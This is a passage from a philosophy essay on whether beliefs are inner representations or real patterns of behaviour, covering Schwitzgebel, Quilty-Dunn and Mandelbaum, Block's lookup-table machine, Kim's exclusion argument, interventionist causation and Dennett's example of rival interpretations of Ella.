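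In a related experiment, people rank a dozen items, such as albums, then choose between two that they ranked next to each other. When they rank all the items again, the chosen album tends to move up and the rejected one down. People with amnesia, who can't remember their first ranking, show the effect too. But the effect could appear even if nobody's preferences changed. A person may rank two albums next to each other partly by chance, even though she slightly prefers one. She will tend to choose the one she prefers and to rank it higher the second time, so the chosen album will seem to have risen.

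The $1 lie also has a rival explanation, because someone who praised the task for so little money could infer that she must have liked it. Even if Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation is correct, it requires only that beliefs can clash, not that they have separate vehicles. Their better evidence of separation is the sleeper effect, in which people who reject a claim because they distrust its source sometimes come to believe it weeks later. This probably happens because they have forgotten the source but not the claim, so their memory must keep the two apart well enough for one to outlast the other. But the toy network with four weights showed that two items can be separable in this way even if they share every connection.

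A dispositionalist can accept all these inner processes and still say that believing consists in the dispositions they produce. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that we should take beliefs to be whatever does the explaining in our best theory of them. This is reasonable if the states psychologists discover match the beliefs people ascribe to each other, but cases where people seem to half-believe something suggest that the two often don't match.

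### People who half-believe

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that representations seem to be either present or absent, whereas belief is often somewhere in between. On his view, each belief has a dispositional stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that people associate with it. If Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, he will tend to say so, look there when he wants one, feel surprised if it has gone, and infer that there is beer in the house. Having the belief means matching the stereotype closely enough for the purpose at hand. Some exceptions don't count against Joe's having the belief, such as telling a guest there is no beer because he is too stingy to share it.

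Schwitzgebel's examples are people who match only part of a stereotype. Ellen learned Spanish at school and will agree that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet when she speaks Spanish, she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine if the anarchist is a man. Geraldine sincerely denies that her teenage son Adam smokes marijuana, and criticises a friend whose daughter does. But she feels afraid when Adam comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. Schwitzgebel himself is gradually forgetting an old telephone number and can no longer recall it without a prompt.

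These people differ from someone who is merely unsure. Geraldine is quite certain in one situation and quite certain of the opposite in another, whereas someone who is 60% confident that Adam smokes will hesitate whenever the subject comes up. Schwitzgebel thinks once we have described all her dispositions, there is nothing left to discover about what Geraldine really believes. He calls this kind of theory superficial, meaning that belief lies in what a person does, feels and infers rather than in the causes of these things. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count Dennett as a superficialist too, although Dennett's test is successful prediction and gives no special place to feelings.

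They reply that a person can store contradictory beliefs in separate fragments. The philosopher David Lewis believed that a street and a railway were parallel, while also believing that one ran north–south and the other east–west. Similarly, Geraldine may have stored both the belief that Adam smokes and the belief that he doesn't, and different situations may bring up different ones. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this also explains why she is so hard on her friend. On their view, any mention of teenagers smoking activates both beliefs, and criticising somebody else relieves the discomfort this causes. They also suggest that the half-forgotten number may still be in memory but harder to reach.

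Fragments can explain almost any mixture of behaviour unless there is independent evidence of what each fragment contains. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that reaction times could provide some of this evidence. Other things being equal, people should confirm a stored belief, such as that there are eight planets, faster than one they have to infer, such as that there are fewer than 127 planets. They admit that other things are often not equal, since someone may take longer to remember an old password than to work out that there are more atoms in the universe than presidents called Bush.

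In a later paper, *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel complains that representationalists commit themselves to "a cartoon sketch of the mind". One of his objections is that it is unclear which representations are supposed to cause behavior. When Anna opens the fridge, for example, the cause could be "There is milk in the fridge", "There is milk at home" or "The carton is where I left it". Reaction times might help to choose between them. If they didn't, it would be hard to defend the claim that exactly one of these sentences was in her head.

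### Moore and Botterill's reply to Schwitzgebel

In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) argue that Schwitzgebel's account treats in-between cases alike even though they have different causes. Someone who slowly forgets an old friend's name has trouble retrieving a stored belief. Antonio, who feels sure in church that there is a higher power but won't defend this in a debate, has two conflicting beliefs. Ben reads that a bridge is closed but drives towards it the next morning, probably because an unconscious habit controls his driving. In each case, there is more to find out than which dispositions the person has.

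This is an advantage of looking at inner states, but to get it, Moore and Botterill accept that having a representation doesn't settle what a person really believes, and that this question may have no clear answer. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum likewise concede that their theory often conflicts with our intuitions about who believes what. If a representation with the right content doesn't settle whether Geraldine believes that Adam smokes, then having the belief can't simply consist in having the representation.

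Moore and Botterill also object to dispositional stereotypes. What people do depends on all their beliefs and desires together, so most beliefs have no typical effects of their own. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. may get up to catch a train or stay in bed. Believing that Napoleon died on St Helena hardly disposes anyone to do anything except give the right answer if asked, and only if they want to be helpful. Moore and Botterill compare defining beliefs by their effects to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes by various means of transport.

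This is a serious problem for an account that gives each belief its own stereotype. It is less serious for Dennett, who never tries to predict behaviour from one belief at a time. An observer who takes the intentional stance ascribes a whole set of beliefs and desires, and the pattern belongs to the set. The set includes the belief about Napoleon because that belief helps to predict what someone will say in a quiz, given everything else she believes and wants.

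Moore and Botterill think people store beliefs in many formats, including images, maps, tastes and smells, so they do not defend the view that beliefs are sentences in the head either. For example, people can recognise a friend's face, but a description of it in words would fit many other people equally well.

### A machine that looks up its answers

The experiments concern people, whose behaviour might have the kind of cause that representationalists expect. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block asked what we should say about a machine that behaves like a human, but whose behaviour has a very different cause. His view, which he called psychologism, is that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Two systems could therefore be alike in everything they do and would do, even though only one is intelligent.

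Suppose programmers write down every sensible conversation that two people could have by typing to each other for an hour, and a machine stores these conversations in a table. Each time a person types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next reply. The person would notice nothing odd, but the machine never works anything out. If it prints "I prefer tea to coffee", it seems wrong to conclude that it believes this.

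The table needs a reply for every series of remarks that the person could have typed. If each remark has w words, and there are about b sensible choices for each word, there are bʷ possible remarks and bʷⁿ possible series of n remarks. With ten choices per word and ten words per remark, the table grows like this:

| Remarks by the person | Replies needed for that point in the conversation |
|---|---|
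| 1 | 10¹⁰ |
| 2 | 10²⁰ |
| 8 | 10⁸⁰ |
| 60 | 10⁶⁰⁰ |

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If the person types one remark a minute, the machine will need that many replies after eight minutes. The assumptions are crude, but changing them makes little difference. With five choices per word instead of ten, the number of replies passes 10⁸⁰ at the twelfth remark.

Nobody could ever build Block's machine, because it would have to be far bigger than the universe, so Dennett can say that human-like conversation is still excellent evidence of belief. Block can agree, because his claim is about what intelligence is rather than how to detect it. If having beliefs is just behaving in a certain pattern, such a machine would have them. But it is unclear how far to trust our intuitions about a machine that large.

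Someone could also accept that the machine has beliefs, because its replies contain the same pattern as a person's and so pass the compression test. But the machine has no senses, and the programmers finished the table before the conversation began, so it can't find out whether it is raining. When it says that it had eggs for breakfast, nothing connects this with any eggs. It therefore lacks the rich connections to the world that Dennett expects of a believer. By Schwitzgebel's standard, it would also have to feel surprise and disappointment at the right moments.

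### A body controlled from elsewhere

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a case without the first of these shortcomings. He imagined a body that looks human and walks, talks and reacts to its surroundings as a person would. A computer on Mars controls the body by radio. The computer stores a vast but finite list of what a typical person would do next after every possible series of stimuli.

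Only the computer's list can explain why this puppet might lack beliefs. The distance to Mars does not explain it, because if the radio connected the body to a living brain that had always controlled it, most people would say that the two together made up a person with beliefs. Outside control is not enough to explain it either. If a Martian worked the body by hand, as in Egan's example, the beliefs behind its behaviour would be the Martian's. Anyone who knew about the Martian could also predict the body better, for example by expecting it to collapse when the Martian fell asleep. Peacocke's computer differs from the Martian because it has no purposes of its own and never gets tired.

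Those who think the puppet has beliefs can point to what it does, such as greeting its neighbours and throwing balls to their children. Block warns elsewhere that such descriptions already assume mental causes. Movements that count as throwing when one mental state causes them might be a dance to get rid of ants when another does. To avoid assuming what he needs to show, Dennett has to start from movements and sounds. He can, because people who ascribe beliefs to the puppet will correctly predict where its arms will go. The dispute is then about whether a pattern that supports such predictions is enough for belief, whatever produces it.

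### What has to be inside

The table has a vast number of discrete parts, and a programmer could delete any one of them without affecting the rest, but it has no way to use the same information twice. Suppose someone tells the machine that the milk is finished. It moves to another part of the table, where all the replies fit this news, but only because the programmers worked out each one separately, including the replies about tea and breakfast. If they had made a mistake about the milk, they would have to correct every affected entry by hand.

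In a person such as Anna, one piece of news about the milk affects many responses. The size of the table shows that anything able to converse for an hour must work somewhat like this, because it must be able to produce an enormous number of replies from a far smaller store of information. Dennett can therefore accept that belief needs some inner organisation and still treat behaviour as evidence of belief.

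Sentences in a language of thought would provide this organisation, and so would a distributed encoding. Even Network A reused its information to some extent, since each weight affected many answers. Systematicity requires more specific reuse, in which whatever represents Ann contributes to every thought about her. Neither kind of reuse requires a separate vehicle for each belief.

It is less clear whether the inner state must have the content of the belief. The chess program uses the same scoring rule to choose moves in countless positions, so it reuses information in a way the table does not. Yet no part of the program has the content "get the queen out early". Block concluded that some kinds of processing don't produce intelligence, not that only one kind does. His machine counts against the view that a believer could have any kind of inner processing, but it is no evidence that beliefs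 are stored one by one.

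## Whether a belief without its own inner state can cause action

Whatever goes on inside Anna, people say that she opens the fridge because she believes there is milk in it. Most of them would take "because" literally, to mean that her belief makes her act. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that a belief is a pattern:

1. Beliefs cause actions.
2. Only concrete states, which exist at a particular time and place, can cause anything.
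3. A pattern is not a concrete state.
4. So beliefs are not patterns.

Dennett calls beliefs abstract objects, rather like centres of gravity, which invites the objection that they cannot cause action. He quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske, who points out that the Earth pulls on every part of the Moon, not just on its centre of gravity. The centre of gravity is a mathematical point that makes the total pull easier to calculate. If Anna's belief is similar, it helps other people predict what she will do but does not cause her arm to move.

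If a belief has a distributed encoding, a concrete state can still cause the action. Someone who thinks that no inner state carries the belief's content has to reject premise 2.

Another objection is that beliefs are too closely tied to actions to cause them. If believing that there is milk in the fridge consists partly in being disposed to open it, then citing the belief to explain why Anna opened it looks like the explanation Molière mocked, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". But a belief ascription links many kinds of evidence to many kinds of behaviour. Someone who hears Anna say at breakfast that she has bought milk can predict that she will walk past the shop at six without stopping. Knowing that opium has a dormitive virtue lets us predict only that it will put people to sleep, which is the effect the virtue was supposed to explain.

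### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed an objection that applies even if patterns can in principle be causes. Suppose that the physical state of Anna's body and surroundings, just before she reaches out, is enough to make her arm move. If her belief is something other than that physical state, then either the movement has two sufficient causes, as when two bullets hit a man at the same moment and either alone would have killed him, or her belief contributes nothing. It is hard to accept that every deliberate action has two sufficient causes, so her belief seems to contribute nothing. Kim therefore thought that anyone who wants to say that beliefs cause actions should find a way to reduce beliefs to physical states.

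The argument is also a problem for distributed encodings. Many slightly different states of Anna's brain would count as believing that there is milk, so her belief is not identical to the exact state she is in. But similar reasoning seems to apply beyond the mind. Many arrangements of molecules give a gas the same temperature, and the exact arrangement is enough to determine what happens next, yet heating a boiler still raises the pressure. Kim could reply that temperature is the average energy of the molecules, so there is only one cause. A defender of patterns can then ask why beliefs should be different, if a belief is a feature of the whole brain much as temperature is a feature of the whole gas.

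### The "Free Lunch" sign

In a footnote to *Real Patterns*, Dennett writes that several readers of a draft took him to mean that beliefs have no causal powers. He blames this misreading on an overly simple idea of causation. He thinks anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has already found a causal power, "a difference in the world that makes a subsequent difference testable" by manipulating variables.

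Dennett's example is a sign in a restaurant window that reads "Free Lunch". It will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more of the people who see it will believe that they can eat for nothing. Somebody could test this by putting up signs in English and Japanese, some red and some blue, in both cities. If crowd sizes depend on which language passers-by can read and hardly at all on the colour, the best way to predict and control crowd sizes is through what people believe. Dennett adds that such a regularity can be causal even if we can state it only in terms of beliefs and can't derive it from general laws.

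Dennett's claim about predictive patterns is too strong if taken literally, since a falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't cause it. But the barometer fails the test of manipulation he mentions in the same sentence, because nobody can bring on a storm by pushing the needle down. The experiment with the signs therefore supports his conclusion better than successful prediction alone would.

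### Interventions and program explanations

James Woodward and other philosophers have built an account of causation on this kind of test. On this interventionist account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention changes X without affecting Y by any other route. For example, Anna's flatmate could text her that he has finished the milk, and she would stop at the shop. To check that she wasn't just reacting to the buzz of her phone, he could send a text of the same length about finishing a book.

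On this account, X and Y are variables. They only need at least two possible values and don't have to be concrete things, so Premise 2 is false. It also conflicts with ordinary explanations, since a lack of milk can cause Anna to go to the shop even though a lack is not a concrete state.

Ladyman calls the rise in a gas's temperature the difference-making cause of the rise in its pressure, even though nobody can heat a gas without changing how its molecules move. If the molecules had moved in other ways with the same average energy, the pressure would have risen just as much. This example counts against an objection that Kim's defenders can make, that no experiment could show Anna's belief made the difference because nobody can change it without changing her brain. Ladyman also rejects the idea that a higher level intervenes directly in a lower one, because a whole acts through its parts.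 Similarly, Anna's belief does not give her arm a second push on top of the one from her nerves, so the comparison with two bullets is misleading.

Ladyman denies that gliders in the Game of Life are causes, because the cells don't really interact and the real mechanism is in the computer that runs the game. Gliders do count as causes by the interventionist test, since deleting one changes what happens to the eater in its path. This disagreement matters less for beliefs, because Anna's neurons do interact.

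Some philosophers will still feel that only a physical push counts as causing, and Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's idea of a program explanation allows for this. Suppose a sealed flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. One molecule hits the glass hard enough to start the crack. The water's temperature makes it almost certain that some molecule will hit that hard, though the temperature itself does not hit anything. Jackson and Pettit compare this to a computer program, which ensures that certain things happen without itself moving any electrons. If beliefs work the same way, Dennett can let Kim reserve the word "cause" for physical pushes and still say that Anna's belief explains her action. The belief explains why she would have opened the fridge even if her neurons had fired in a slightly different order.

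### Which groupings support interventions

Both accounts assume that it does not matter much how X gets its value. This assumption fails for total cholesterol. A patient's total may rise because of LDL cholesterol, which increases the risk of heart disease, or because of HDL cholesterol, which does not, so raising the total has no single effect on that risk. A coarse variable supports interventions only if the different fine-grained ways of setting it have the same effect.

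Consider a machine with four states that follow one another in a fixed order. We can describe it more simply by calling states 1 and 2 "A" and states 3 and 4 "B", or by calling states 1 and 3 "C" and states 2 and 4 "D".

| State now | Next state | Described as A or B | Described as C or D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | A → B | C → C |
| 2 | 4 | A → B | D → D |
| 3 | 2 | B → A | C → D |
| 4 | 1 | B → A | D → C |

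If you put the machine in A, it will be in B one step later, whether you used state 1 or state 2. But if you put it in C, the result depends on whether you used state 1 or state 3. "Believes that there is no milk" is like A if Anna goes to the shop whether she sees an empty carton or her flatmate texts her. "Has just had a text" is like C, because she goes to the shop after some texts but not others.

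For machines that change at random, the condition uses P(x → y), the probability that state y follows state x. For any groups G and H, the sum of P(x → y) over all y in H must be the same for every x in G.

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses this condition to say when a natural system has a level that works like software. When a computer executes c = a + b, the result depends on the values of a and b, whatever the electrons in its transistors are doing. The paper calls a level causally closed if people can make every intervention that matters to it without checking the details below. It proves that this property is equivalent to another, that knowing those details would not improve predictions of what happens at that level. *Emergence* (2025), a survey across the sciences, accepts this result but says it is unclear how either property relates to novelty,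 which many people take to define emergence.

One of their examples is a gas of molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule is picked at random and moves to the other chamber with probability q. Suppose that 30 of 40 molecules are on the left. That number will fall by one with probability 0.75q and rise by one with probability 0.25q. These probabilities are the same for all of the about 848 million possible sets of 30 molecules.

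A more relevant example is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory that stores patterns of activity in the connections between its neurons. Each neuron is either on or off, and each connection helps to store every pattern. Suppose the network has 100 neurons and one stored pattern, and its current activity matches the pattern at 90 neurons. Rosas and colleagues measure the similarity as matches minus mismatches, divided by the number of neurons, which gives 0.8. The network's next step depends only on this number and the stored pattern, although there are about 17 trillion ways to choose the ten mismatched neurons. With several stored patterns, the next step depends on how similar the current activity is to each.

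This shows that a system can store its memories in shared connections and still have causes at the level of whole memories. It doesn't show that human beliefs work this way, since the network is a model of recall, and Rosas and colleagues say their theory is hard to apply to data from large systems. They also note that pure noise is causally closed, because no details help to predict it, so something must also make a difference to count as a cause.

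Behaviour alone may not reveal whether a grouping meets the condition. In another of their machines, states 1 and 3 lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 lead to 3 or 4. A record that shows only whether the machine is in {1, 2} or {3, 4} looks like a series of coin tosses, but someone who knows the exact state can predict the next group every time.

Beliefs probably never meet the condition exactly. Anna will be surer that the milk is finished if she has seen the empty carton than if she has only had a text from a flatmate who likes practical jokes. Her actions also depend on her other beliefs and desires, so the groups have to reflect all of these together. Still, a variable can be useful if the different ways of setting it have roughly the same effect, as in the gas laws.

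Beim Graben points out that a higher-level description also needs stable conditions at the lower level. Temperature, for example, is defined for gases in thermal equilibrium. Perhaps belief likewise applies to people whose dispositions are fairly settled. Geraldine, who half-believes that her son Adam smokes marijuana, acts as if she believed it in some moods but not in others. The variable "believes that Adam smokes" therefore predicts her actions poorly, even if it works well for her neighbours.

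### Two sufficient reasons

Ramsey and colleagues describe a harder case in support of their claim that folk psychology assumes propositional modularity. Alice wants to send some e-mails and to talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do both at her office. Either reason would be enough to make her go. Yet most people would accept that she might have gone only to talk to her assistant, and that her wish to send e-mails played no part. If she had not wanted to talk to him, her wish to send e-mails might have led her to go anyway.

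The same can happen with inferences. Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and to have come back on the morning train. He also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He concludes that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

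The obvious test is to ask what Alice would have done without one of her reasons:

| Wants to send e-mails | Wants to see her assistant | Goes to the office |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | No |

The table is the same whichever reason moved her. If we start from the first row, removing either wish alone makes no difference, so by this test neither was a cause. An interventionist can remove one wish first and then check whether removing the other makes a difference. It does, whichever wish is removed first, so by this second test both were causes. Neither test can show that only one was. Thinking of the wishes as programs doesn't help, because each wish would have ensured that she went.

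A similar case without beliefs is two children throwing stones at a window. The first stone breaks it, and the second would have broken it otherwise, but anyone can see which stone did it by following their paths through the air. If Alice had a separate inner sentence for each wish, a scientist could in principle follow the steps from each sentence to her decision. It is less clear what there would be to follow if her wishes were only patterns in her behaviour.

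Defenders of patterns can reply that Alice's other actions may show why she went to the office. If her assistant leaves at noon, and she hurries out at half past eleven and knocks on his door before going to her desk, she probably went to see him. Similarly, if Clouseau hears that the hotel opened specially for a wedding, and he hesitates until he remembers the train, he probably based his conclusion on the hotel. But Alice could also have set out to send e-mails and changed her mind on the stairs, and in some cases she would do the same things in the same order for either reason.

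Dennett does not discuss Alice in *Real Patterns*. Discussing another case, he accepts that details from the moments before an action could favour one interpretation over another, but says that anyone who looks for such details in advance has dropped from the intentional stance to the design or physical stance.

Inside a distributed encoding, there may be something to follow after all. Suppose that a toy network like the one that learned P, Q and R stores both of Clouseau's beliefs in its four weights, which start at zero. Learning about the hotel adds 0.25 to every weight. Learning about the train adds 0.5 to the first and third weights and subtracts 0.5 from the others. The weights are then 0.75, −0.25, 0.75 and −0.25. The network concludes that the butler is lying if the weighted total of its inputs is at least 1. Here are three occasions on which it reaches that conclusion:

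| Activity of the four units | Contribution of the hotel belief | Contribution of the train belief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75, 0.25, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

On the first occasion, if the activity is kept the same, subtracting what the network learned about the hotel would reduce the total to 0, but subtracting what it learned about the train would change nothing. So there is a fact about which belief the network used, even though every weight stores both. The first test failed because the other belief could take over, and keeping the activity fixed prevents this. In a brain, the contributions would rarely be exactly 1 and 0, but 0.9 and 0.1 would be enough to say that Clouseau relied mainly on his belief about the hotel.

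If Dennett accepts this reply, Alice's reason for acting depends partly on a process inside her, and two people could behave identically for different reasons. He could still hold that having a belief means fitting a pattern, and leave it to people who study the process to find out which belief she acted on.

He could instead say that if all the evidence from behaviour leaves open which reason moved her, there is no fact about which one did. This would give up a distinction that Davidson made famous in 1963, between having a reason for an action and acting for that reason. The distinction often matters. Suppose a manager rejects an applicant who lacks a required qualification, and he is also prejudiced against people from her country. Either would have been enough for him to reject her. The applicant will want to know whether he did it out of prejudice, and she won't be satisfied to hear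 that the question has no answer. The distinction can also affect whether a conclusion is reasonable. If Clouseau read about the train in a railway notice but only guessed that the hotel was closed, his conclusion was reasonable only if he based it on what he read about the train.

The loss would be limited to cases like these. Alice would have stayed at home if she had had neither wish, so her wishes together made a difference even if no fact singles out one of them as the cause. But people normally expect the question of which wish caused an action to have an answer, and it would be premature to tell them otherwise before finding out whether brains keep the contributions of different beliefs separate.

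## Rival belief ascriptions and the kind of realism that results

Dennett thinks that in some cases nothing settles what a person believes or wants, whereas Alice had both wishes and the only doubt was which one took her to the office. If beliefs are patterns in what someone does and would do, two different sets of beliefs may fit that person equally well. And if the person has no separate inner state for each belief, nobody can look inside them to find out which set is correct.

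The idea comes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that two translation manuals for the same foreign language could both fit everything its speakers say and would say, yet translate some sentences differently, and that no fact would make one right and the other wrong. Dennett and Davidson accept this and apply it to beliefs, but they disagree about how much it matters.

### Brown and Jones interpret Ella

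In Dennett's example, the gamblers Brown and Jones move from betting on dots to betting on what a woman called Ella will do next. Each bases his bets on a whole set of beliefs, desires and intentions that he ascribes to her. The two sets agree in outline but differ in some details, and both men do well over the years. Then Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't.

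Suppose that they have made 1,000 yes-or-no predictions so far:

| | Predictions | Brown right | Jones right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 900 | 850 | 850 |
| They disagree | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

If Ella does kill herself, Brown wins an important bet, but Dennett denies that this proves Brown's interpretation was better. Jones always expected to be wrong about one time in ten, so he can attribute this failure to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster.

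The arithmetic supports Dennett here. Suppose we want to know whether Brown wins 60% of their disagreements or only half. A single win is 1.2 times as likely if the true figure is 60% as it is if the figure is 50%, which is hardly evidence. Sixty wins in a hundred would be about 7.5 times as likely, which would be a reason to prefer Brown's interpretation.

Dennett adds that there must be no pattern in who wins, because otherwise the loser could use it to correct his scheme. This condition is hard to meet in a case as serious as Ella's. A settled intention to die would normally affect many other things she says and does, so Jones would be wrong about all of them together and could not dismiss his errors as noise. The story is easier to believe if she acted on a sudden impulse or if her intentions kept changing.

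Someone who knew both schemes could also predict better than either man. When Brown and Jones agree, they are right 94% of the time, and when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. By the method used for the dot frames, listing Brown's mistakes takes about 469 bits, while listing the mistakes the two men share and the outcomes of the disputed cases takes about 379. With enough predictions, the saving would exceed the bits needed to state both schemes. This partly supports Dennett, since the better description treats the disputed points as unsettled. But it also gives people who know both schemes a reason not to rely on either one alone.

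Some interpretations still fail. Dennett imagines someone who insists that Ella didn't believe the gun was loaded. This person says she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, a fantasy that occurred to her because of something else again. Each excuse adds more beliefs to the list, until describing her mind takes as many words as describing what she did. An interpretation can also fail because too many of the predictions based on it are wrong.

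It is hard to say how often two good interpretations could both fit the evidence about a person. Dennett compares an interpreter to a cryptographer. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, yet about thirty letters of ordinary English usually leave only one key that makes sense. People give their interpreters far more evidence than that. But interpreters allow for mistakes, whereas a cipher's key has to fit every letter, so there is more room for rival interpretations. Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, reads Dennett as thinking that such rivals are rare and make little practical difference.

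### Two scales or two patterns

Davidson thinks that rival ascriptions are no more troubling than having both Fahrenheit and Celsius. The formula F = 1.8C + 32 converts any reading on one scale to the other, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. Similarly, two interpreters may use different sentences to capture the same thoughts. According to Curry, Davidson also holds that two people who know the same facts about Ella can't rationally disagree about what she believes. The principle of charity, which tells interpreters to make a person as rational and as right about the world as they can, would settle any disagreement.

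Dennett calls the comparison with temperature flawed because Brown and Jones sometimes bet against each other. If two thermometers disagreed about whether a pond would freeze, nobody would say they were merely using different scales. Dennett thinks Davidson could agree with him, but Davidson would then have to admit that the indeterminacy isn't trivial. Charity also faces a difficulty. Curry (2020) points out in *Interpretivism and norms* that people follow many different standards when they ascribe beliefs, so they may not have a single standard that picks out one correct interpretation.

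In Curry's version of Ella's story, Brown and Jones know everything about how she is disposed to act, think and feel, and they predict equally well whether she will kill herself. Brown takes her at her word when she says she wants to die. Jones is convinced that evolution has made people incapable of believing they should die. He says she really believes something else, perhaps that she would go to great lengths to escape her depression, and is confused about her own mind. Curry concludes that Ella believes one thing for Brown and another for Jones, and that both are right. He compares her to a photograph of a striped dress, widely shared online in the 2010s, that about 60% of people see as white and gold and about 30% as blue and black.

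Davidson's comparison suits this version much better than it suits Dennett's. To predict as well as Brown, Jones must have a way to mark the people he expects to kill themselves, and that mark would translate Brown's ascription. Their only remaining disagreement is over Jones's theory about evolution, which may just be false.

In a footnote, Dennett mentions a case in which two people agree exactly about what a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Suppose a device doubles every number it receives, except that it turns 7 into 15. One person calls it a doubling machine with a fault. The other says it was never meant to double 7 and works perfectly. Dennett thinks the question of which machine it really is has no answer. If the device came from a factory, one could look at the designer's plans, but Ella has no designer.

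### Would a discrete vehicle settle the question?

Dennett thinks this kind of indeterminacy can last only if Fodor is wrong about the brain. If Fodor is right, and scientists find a separate state in Ella's brain that led to her act, they would know whether she acted on a lasting state or because something briefly interfered with her usual thinking. Brown and Jones did not know this. The difference between pattern and noise would be a physical fact about her, and that fact could often settle which man was right.

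But the scientists would still have to find out what the state means. It might mean "I should die" or "I should do whatever ends this pain", and either could have led to the same act. Philosophers call this kind of problem the disjunction problem. The standard example is a frog that snaps at passing flies. A state in its brain triggers the snap, but the state could mean that there is a fly, a bug or a small black object.

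Some philosophers, such as Ruth Millikan, look for the answer in evolution, which would take the place of a designer. Frogs that snapped at flies left more descendants because flies are nourishing, not because they are black. This counts against "small black object", but it does not obviously decide between "fly" and "food". The answer is also hard to apply to Ella, because it would be strange if evolution had selected a belief that one should kill oneself. Millikan can reply that the biological function belongs mainly to the mechanisms that form beliefs, not to each belief.

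Meaning can also depend on a person's surroundings. If Anna had an exact duplicate in another town, their brains would be in the same state when each thought "There's milk in my fridge", but they would be thinking about different fridges. Someone who examined only the vehicle could not tell which fridge the belief was about.

Horowitz (2025), in *Posłajko on Belief Similarities and Belief Causation*, goes furthest in separating vehicle from meaning. He thinks that successful belief ascriptions reveal mental structures that have a logical form but no content. If this is even coherent, finding discrete vehicles would not be enough to show that anyone has beliefs.

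A discrete vehicle would still remove some of the indeterminacy and turn the rest into a question about meaning. If the state in Ella's brain also made her look for a new doctor, it would be more likely to mean "I should do whatever ends this pain". Brown and Jones use the same kind of evidence, but theirs is noisier. A distributed encoding could help in much the same way if scientists could read out what it stored about particular topics.

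### Folk psychology and astrology

If more than one interpretation can fit the same behavior, Rorty's view that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders may seem attractive. This view accepts that folk psychology is an enormously popular game whose players agree that it works, but denies that it works because it corresponds to anything real.

Dennett objects that astrology also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns, so Rorty would have to explain how folk psychology differs from astrology other than in the number of people who use it. Dennett's own answer is that people can win bets by relying on folk psychology but not by relying on astrology.

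Evidence against Rorty would therefore have to come from results that the players can't influence by agreeing with each other. For example, we could give an astrologer Anna's date of birth and show a stranger her flatmate's text about the milk. Both would bet on whether she stopped at the shop, and a camera at the door would show who was right. If strangers did no better than astrologers in many such trials, Rorty would have a strong case.

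Dennett assumes that the strangers would win, and in cases like this he is surely right. But Rorty could accept the result and say that calling the pattern "real" adds nothing to the fact that the bets pay off. Dennett leaves that dispute open. He asks only whether beliefs are as real as electrons or centres of gravity, and sets aside what it ultimately means for anything to be real.

### True ascriptions without real beliefs

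In *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), Krzysztof Posłajko argues that beliefs exist but are not real. He reserves the word "real" for what David Lewis called natural properties. On Lewis's view, the members of any collection, however arbitrary, have a property in common. Being either a teaspoon or a person born on a Tuesday is a property that exists, but scientists have no use for it. Natural properties, such as mass, group things that are objectively alike, and some properties are more natural than others.

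Posłajko calls his view minimal non-realism. The introduction to *Unreal Beliefs* (2025), an issue of Studia Semiotyczne about his book, compares believing something with being a chair. It can be true that an object is a chair even if chairs are not a natural kind, and it can be true in the same undemanding sense that Anna believes there is milk in the fridge.

Posłajko denies that belief is a natural kind even by looser standards than Lewis's. Richard Boyd thinks a natural kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together, as natural selection does for a species. Muhammad Ali Khalidi requires only that the category be projectible, so that what we learn from some cases applies to others. Posłajko thinks we lack evidence that belief meets either standard, because psychologists have no agreed way of detecting beliefs and may be using the word for several different things. A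 body of reliable and surprising generalisations about beliefs would be evidence against his view.

Zawidzki, in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, thinks such evidence already exists outside the laboratory. Detectives who trick a suspect into giving himself away rely on knowing what he believes. Posłajko answers that such successes count only if people succeed because they ascribe beliefs. The demand is fair, but cases like Anna's trip to the shop after the text can meet it.

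Zawidzki also compares belief to money. What counts as ten pounds depends on what people believe and want, so money is as hard to explain in physical terms as belief is. But economists need money to make predictions, and he thinks this is enough to make it a natural kind. In case Posłajko also asks for a mechanism, Zawidzki suggests two, and neither is a set of matching brain states.

On Dennett's account, natural selection makes creatures roughly rational, just as programmers make chess computers play good moves. On this view, what exists is a rational pattern of behaviour that selection maintains. Zawidzki admits that selection doesn't always find the best design. The proposal would fail if evolved creatures were so irrational that simpler rules could predict everything that ascribing beliefs to them predicts.

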